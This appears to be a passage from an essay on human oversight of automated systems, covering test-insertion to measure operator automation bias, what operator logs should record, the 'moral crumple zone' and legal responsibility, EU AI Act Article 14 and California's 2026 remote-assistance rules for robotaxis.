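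Operators may learn to spot the tests, for example because the pictures are slightly too sharp or the same room keeps appearing. A high score would then show only that operators recognise tests, and an operator who mistook a real gunman for a test might respond too slowly.

The organisation can check whether operators recognise the tests by showing them 40 past requests, half of them tests, and asking which are which. Someone who is guessing will get 26 or more right only about 4 percent of the time. The organisation can also compare test scores with a recheck of ordinary suggestions. If operators reject 95 percent of the inserted errors but only 60 percent of the real ones, the tests are too easy or too recognisable. This problem casts much more doubt on good scores than on bad ones, because an operator who misses obvious tests is unlikely to do better on subtle errors.

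### What to log

A low detection rate doesn't show why the operator missed the errors. *Keeping an Eye on AI* gives two conditions for noticing a problem. The relevant cues must be accessible, observable and timely, and the person must be able to detect them. A log can show which condition failed if it records exactly what the operator saw, when it appeared and for how long, what the software recommended, and what the operator changed.

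In the two hypothetical cases below, the operator approves a robot's request to enter a room where a man is partly visible behind a desk. Suppose nearly all trained operators can answer such a request correctly within 12 seconds.

| Log entry | First room | Second room |
|---|---|---|
| Software's recommendation | "Empty, go in" | "Empty, go in" |
| Picture appears | 0.3 s after the request | 6 s after the request |
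| Last useful moment for an answer | 20 s after the request | 10 s after the request |
| Time available | 19.7 s | 4 s |
| Operator approves | 1.8 s after the picture appears | 3.9 s after the picture appears |
| Changes to the recommendation | None | None |

The first operator had plenty of time and used less than two seconds of it. The second had only a third of the time the job requires, so the main fault lies with whoever let the robot act on such a delayed image. A record containing only "approved" would make the two cases look identical.

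The log should also record the number of requests waiting and the hours the operator had worked, since the first operator may have been rushing through a queue. Even then, the log can't prove that someone looked at a picture on their screen. Eye tracking would help, but many operators would resent it.

The organisation that keeps the log may have a reason to hide part of it. In October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which stopped and then dragged her 20 feet. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), the state revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had paused the video before the part showing the dragging. An outside body should therefore hold a complete copy of the log that the operator's employer can't edit.

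### The moral crumple zone

After an accident, people often blame whoever was nearest the controls. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses the title term for cases where that person had limited control over an automated system. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the operator takes the blame and protects the technology, even if its designers did not intend this. According to the University of Miami School of Law's *Madeleine Elish on ‘Moral Crumple Zones’*, the reassuring phrase "human in the loop" suggests that human judgement can always overrule the machine, but shared control makes accountability more complicated in practice.

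An Observer column reposted on the blog Memex applies the term to the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, among others. In 1979 a light on their panel suggested that a valve had closed, but it showed only that the valve had received the command to close.

The column's other examples include the safety driver in an Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The driver was looking at a phone and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber, although federal investigators criticised the company for supervising its drivers weakly and failing to guard against their complacency. Uber had also reduced the crew from two people to one. The driver could probably have prevented the death by watching the road, so some blame was fair, but Uber had created a job that people are known to do badly.

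There is a good case for holding operators answerable. Relatives of someone who dies deserve more than the explanation that a system failed, and an operator who knows that nobody will ask about a decision has less reason to look carefully. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested the second point in 2000 with another simulated flying task. Participants held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer automation-bias errors. Accountability in a laboratory means explaining oneself to a researcher, so the result supports asking operators to justify their decisions more than it supports prosecuting them.

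Whether blame is fair depends on what the operator could have done. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites four requirements for an effective overseer: the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, self-control and fitting intentions. These requirements are meant for judging whether oversight works, but they are also a reasonable test for blame. The operator at the second room had no real power to change the outcome, and the ground commander at Uruzgan lacked information that the analysts had. I found no reason in the log to excuse the operator at the first room.

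Some researchers try to quantify a person's share of responsibility. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) does so partly by comparing how well the person and the automation detect targets. Such measures can reveal when a person's role is token, but they don't determine the person's duty. An operator who accepts every suggestion has almost no influence on the outcome, but may still be at fault for not checking the suggestions.

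### Operator, commander, employer and maker

The law treats the four parties differently. The table gives broad rules, and details vary between countries.

| Party | When the law can hold them responsible | Common gap |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | For deliberate crimes and for serious carelessness | An honest mistake is usually no crime, and few operators could pay damages |
| Commander | For unlawful orders, and for failing to stop or punish crimes they knew or should have known about | If no subordinate committed a crime, there was none to stop |
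| Employer | For employees' negligence at work, and for its own poor staffing or training | Governments are often immune, especially for combat |
| Maker | For harm from a defective product, often without proof of carelessness | American military suppliers have a defence if the government approved the design |

In war, several gaps in responsibility can apply to the same attack. Suppose software marks a family's truck as a military vehicle and an operator, honestly believing the label, approves the attack after 20 seconds. The operator probably committed no war crime, in which case the commander didn't fail to prevent one. The family can't easily sue the state or the supplier. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons gives victims no claim because it is internal policy.

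American police officers are often immune from civil claims unless they broke a clearly established rule, and courts have decided little about robots. A city is liable under federal civil rights law only if its own policy or custom caused the violation. In Dallas, the police chief approved the robot plan, which would have made it easier to attribute the decision to the city.

The gap is narrower for robotaxis because one company often develops the software and runs the remote service. The company can't avoid liability by blaming its own operator, since an employer is normally liable for an employee's negligence. New EU product liability rules, which cover products sold from 9 December 2026, also treat software as a product.

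### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is the best-known law that requires human oversight. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system in a safe state. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law can exempt the police.

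Article 14 lists abilities operators should have but sets no detection rate. A provider might try to satisfy the part on automation bias with a warning on the login screen, but inserting test cases into operators' work would measure whether they trust the system too much.

IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* adds that if a system causes harm, it will matter how closely the person in charge followed the provider's instructions. The provider's written instructions could then create a moral crumple zone, because the provider can require operators to verify every label even if the system gives them four seconds to do it.

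These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. The National Law Review lists law enforcement in the first group.

The Act excludes AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 2*). Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24* gives the official reason, which is that public international law is the more appropriate framework for military AI. A police force that bought an army's drone couldn't rely on the exclusion, but its drone would be high-risk only if its use appeared on the Act's list. Article 14 largely doesn't cover robotaxis either. Cars are among the products with their own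 safety laws to which only a few of the Act's articles apply, and Article 14 isn't one of those articles (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 2*).

### Rules for remote assistance of vehicles

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted rules for remote staff on 28 April 2026. Both remote drivers and remote assistants need training and a driving licence. The DMV accepts foreign licences, so staff can work abroad. About half of Waymo's assistants do, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Remote drivers of heavy trucks may drive for no more than 11 hours in a 14-hour shift, but remote drivers of ordinary cars have no such limit.

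California police can now send the manufacturer a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) says this began on 1 July 2026, while the Assembly paper says 1 January. The manufacturer receives the notice even if a remote assistant gave the car a wrong answer, so the assistant doesn't take the blame. The notice has no set penalty. The DMV can restrict a manufacturer's fleet, area or hours, but the Assembly paper found it unclear what, if anything, would follow from a notice.

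The paper also lists data that the DMV may request after a notice, such as video, speed, braking and steering. It doesn't mention the question a remote assistant received or the answer they gave, which would be the most useful records after an error like the one in Austin. The DMV can ask for more through a separate information notice, so it should request the assistant's log.

The California DMV used to collect reports of every "disengagement", when a test car's automated mode switched off. It dropped them because, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*, they mixed routine precautions with real failures and gave little insight into safety. Companies must now report "immobilizations" instead, but a stop counts only if someone has to retrieve the car or drive it away. A car that blocks a lane for ten minutes until a remote assistant's advice gets it moving apparently doesn't count.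 Companies also keep secret how often their cars request help, so the public has little information for judging their remote assistance.

Another California law, SB 1246, takes effect on 1 July 2028. According to CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026), it will require remote drivers to work in the United States and hold a licence valid in California. An earlier draft, which the California Legislature analysed, applied similar limits to remote assistants and required at least one assistant or remote driver for every three robotaxis. A fleet of 3,000 cars would have needed at least 1,000 people, compared with Waymo's 70.

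The final law requires enough communications capacity for the largest number of simultaneous remote sessions. That should prevent overloaded connections, but a car can still wait in a queue if too few people are on duty. Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026) reports that companies will face penalties of up to $10,000 per vehicle for blocking emergency crews for more than 30 minutes. This at least gives them a financial reason to hire more staff.

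No federal standard covers remote assistance. In March 2026 the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) asked the federal road-safety regulator to investigate and promised a bill on remote staff's location, qualifications and connection delays. The Transportation Department's September strategy for automated vehicles created no binding duties.

Other states are still deciding whom to punish when a driverless car breaks the law. KUNC's *Colorado lawmakers seek new rules for driverless cars* (2026) reports that a Waymo car drove through a pedestrian-only farmers' market in Denver as vendors were setting up. State representative Chad Clifford wants a clear way to ticket a car with no driver. A fine would give the company a reason to prevent such errors, but police would still need the remote assistance log to tell whether the software or an operator made the mistake.
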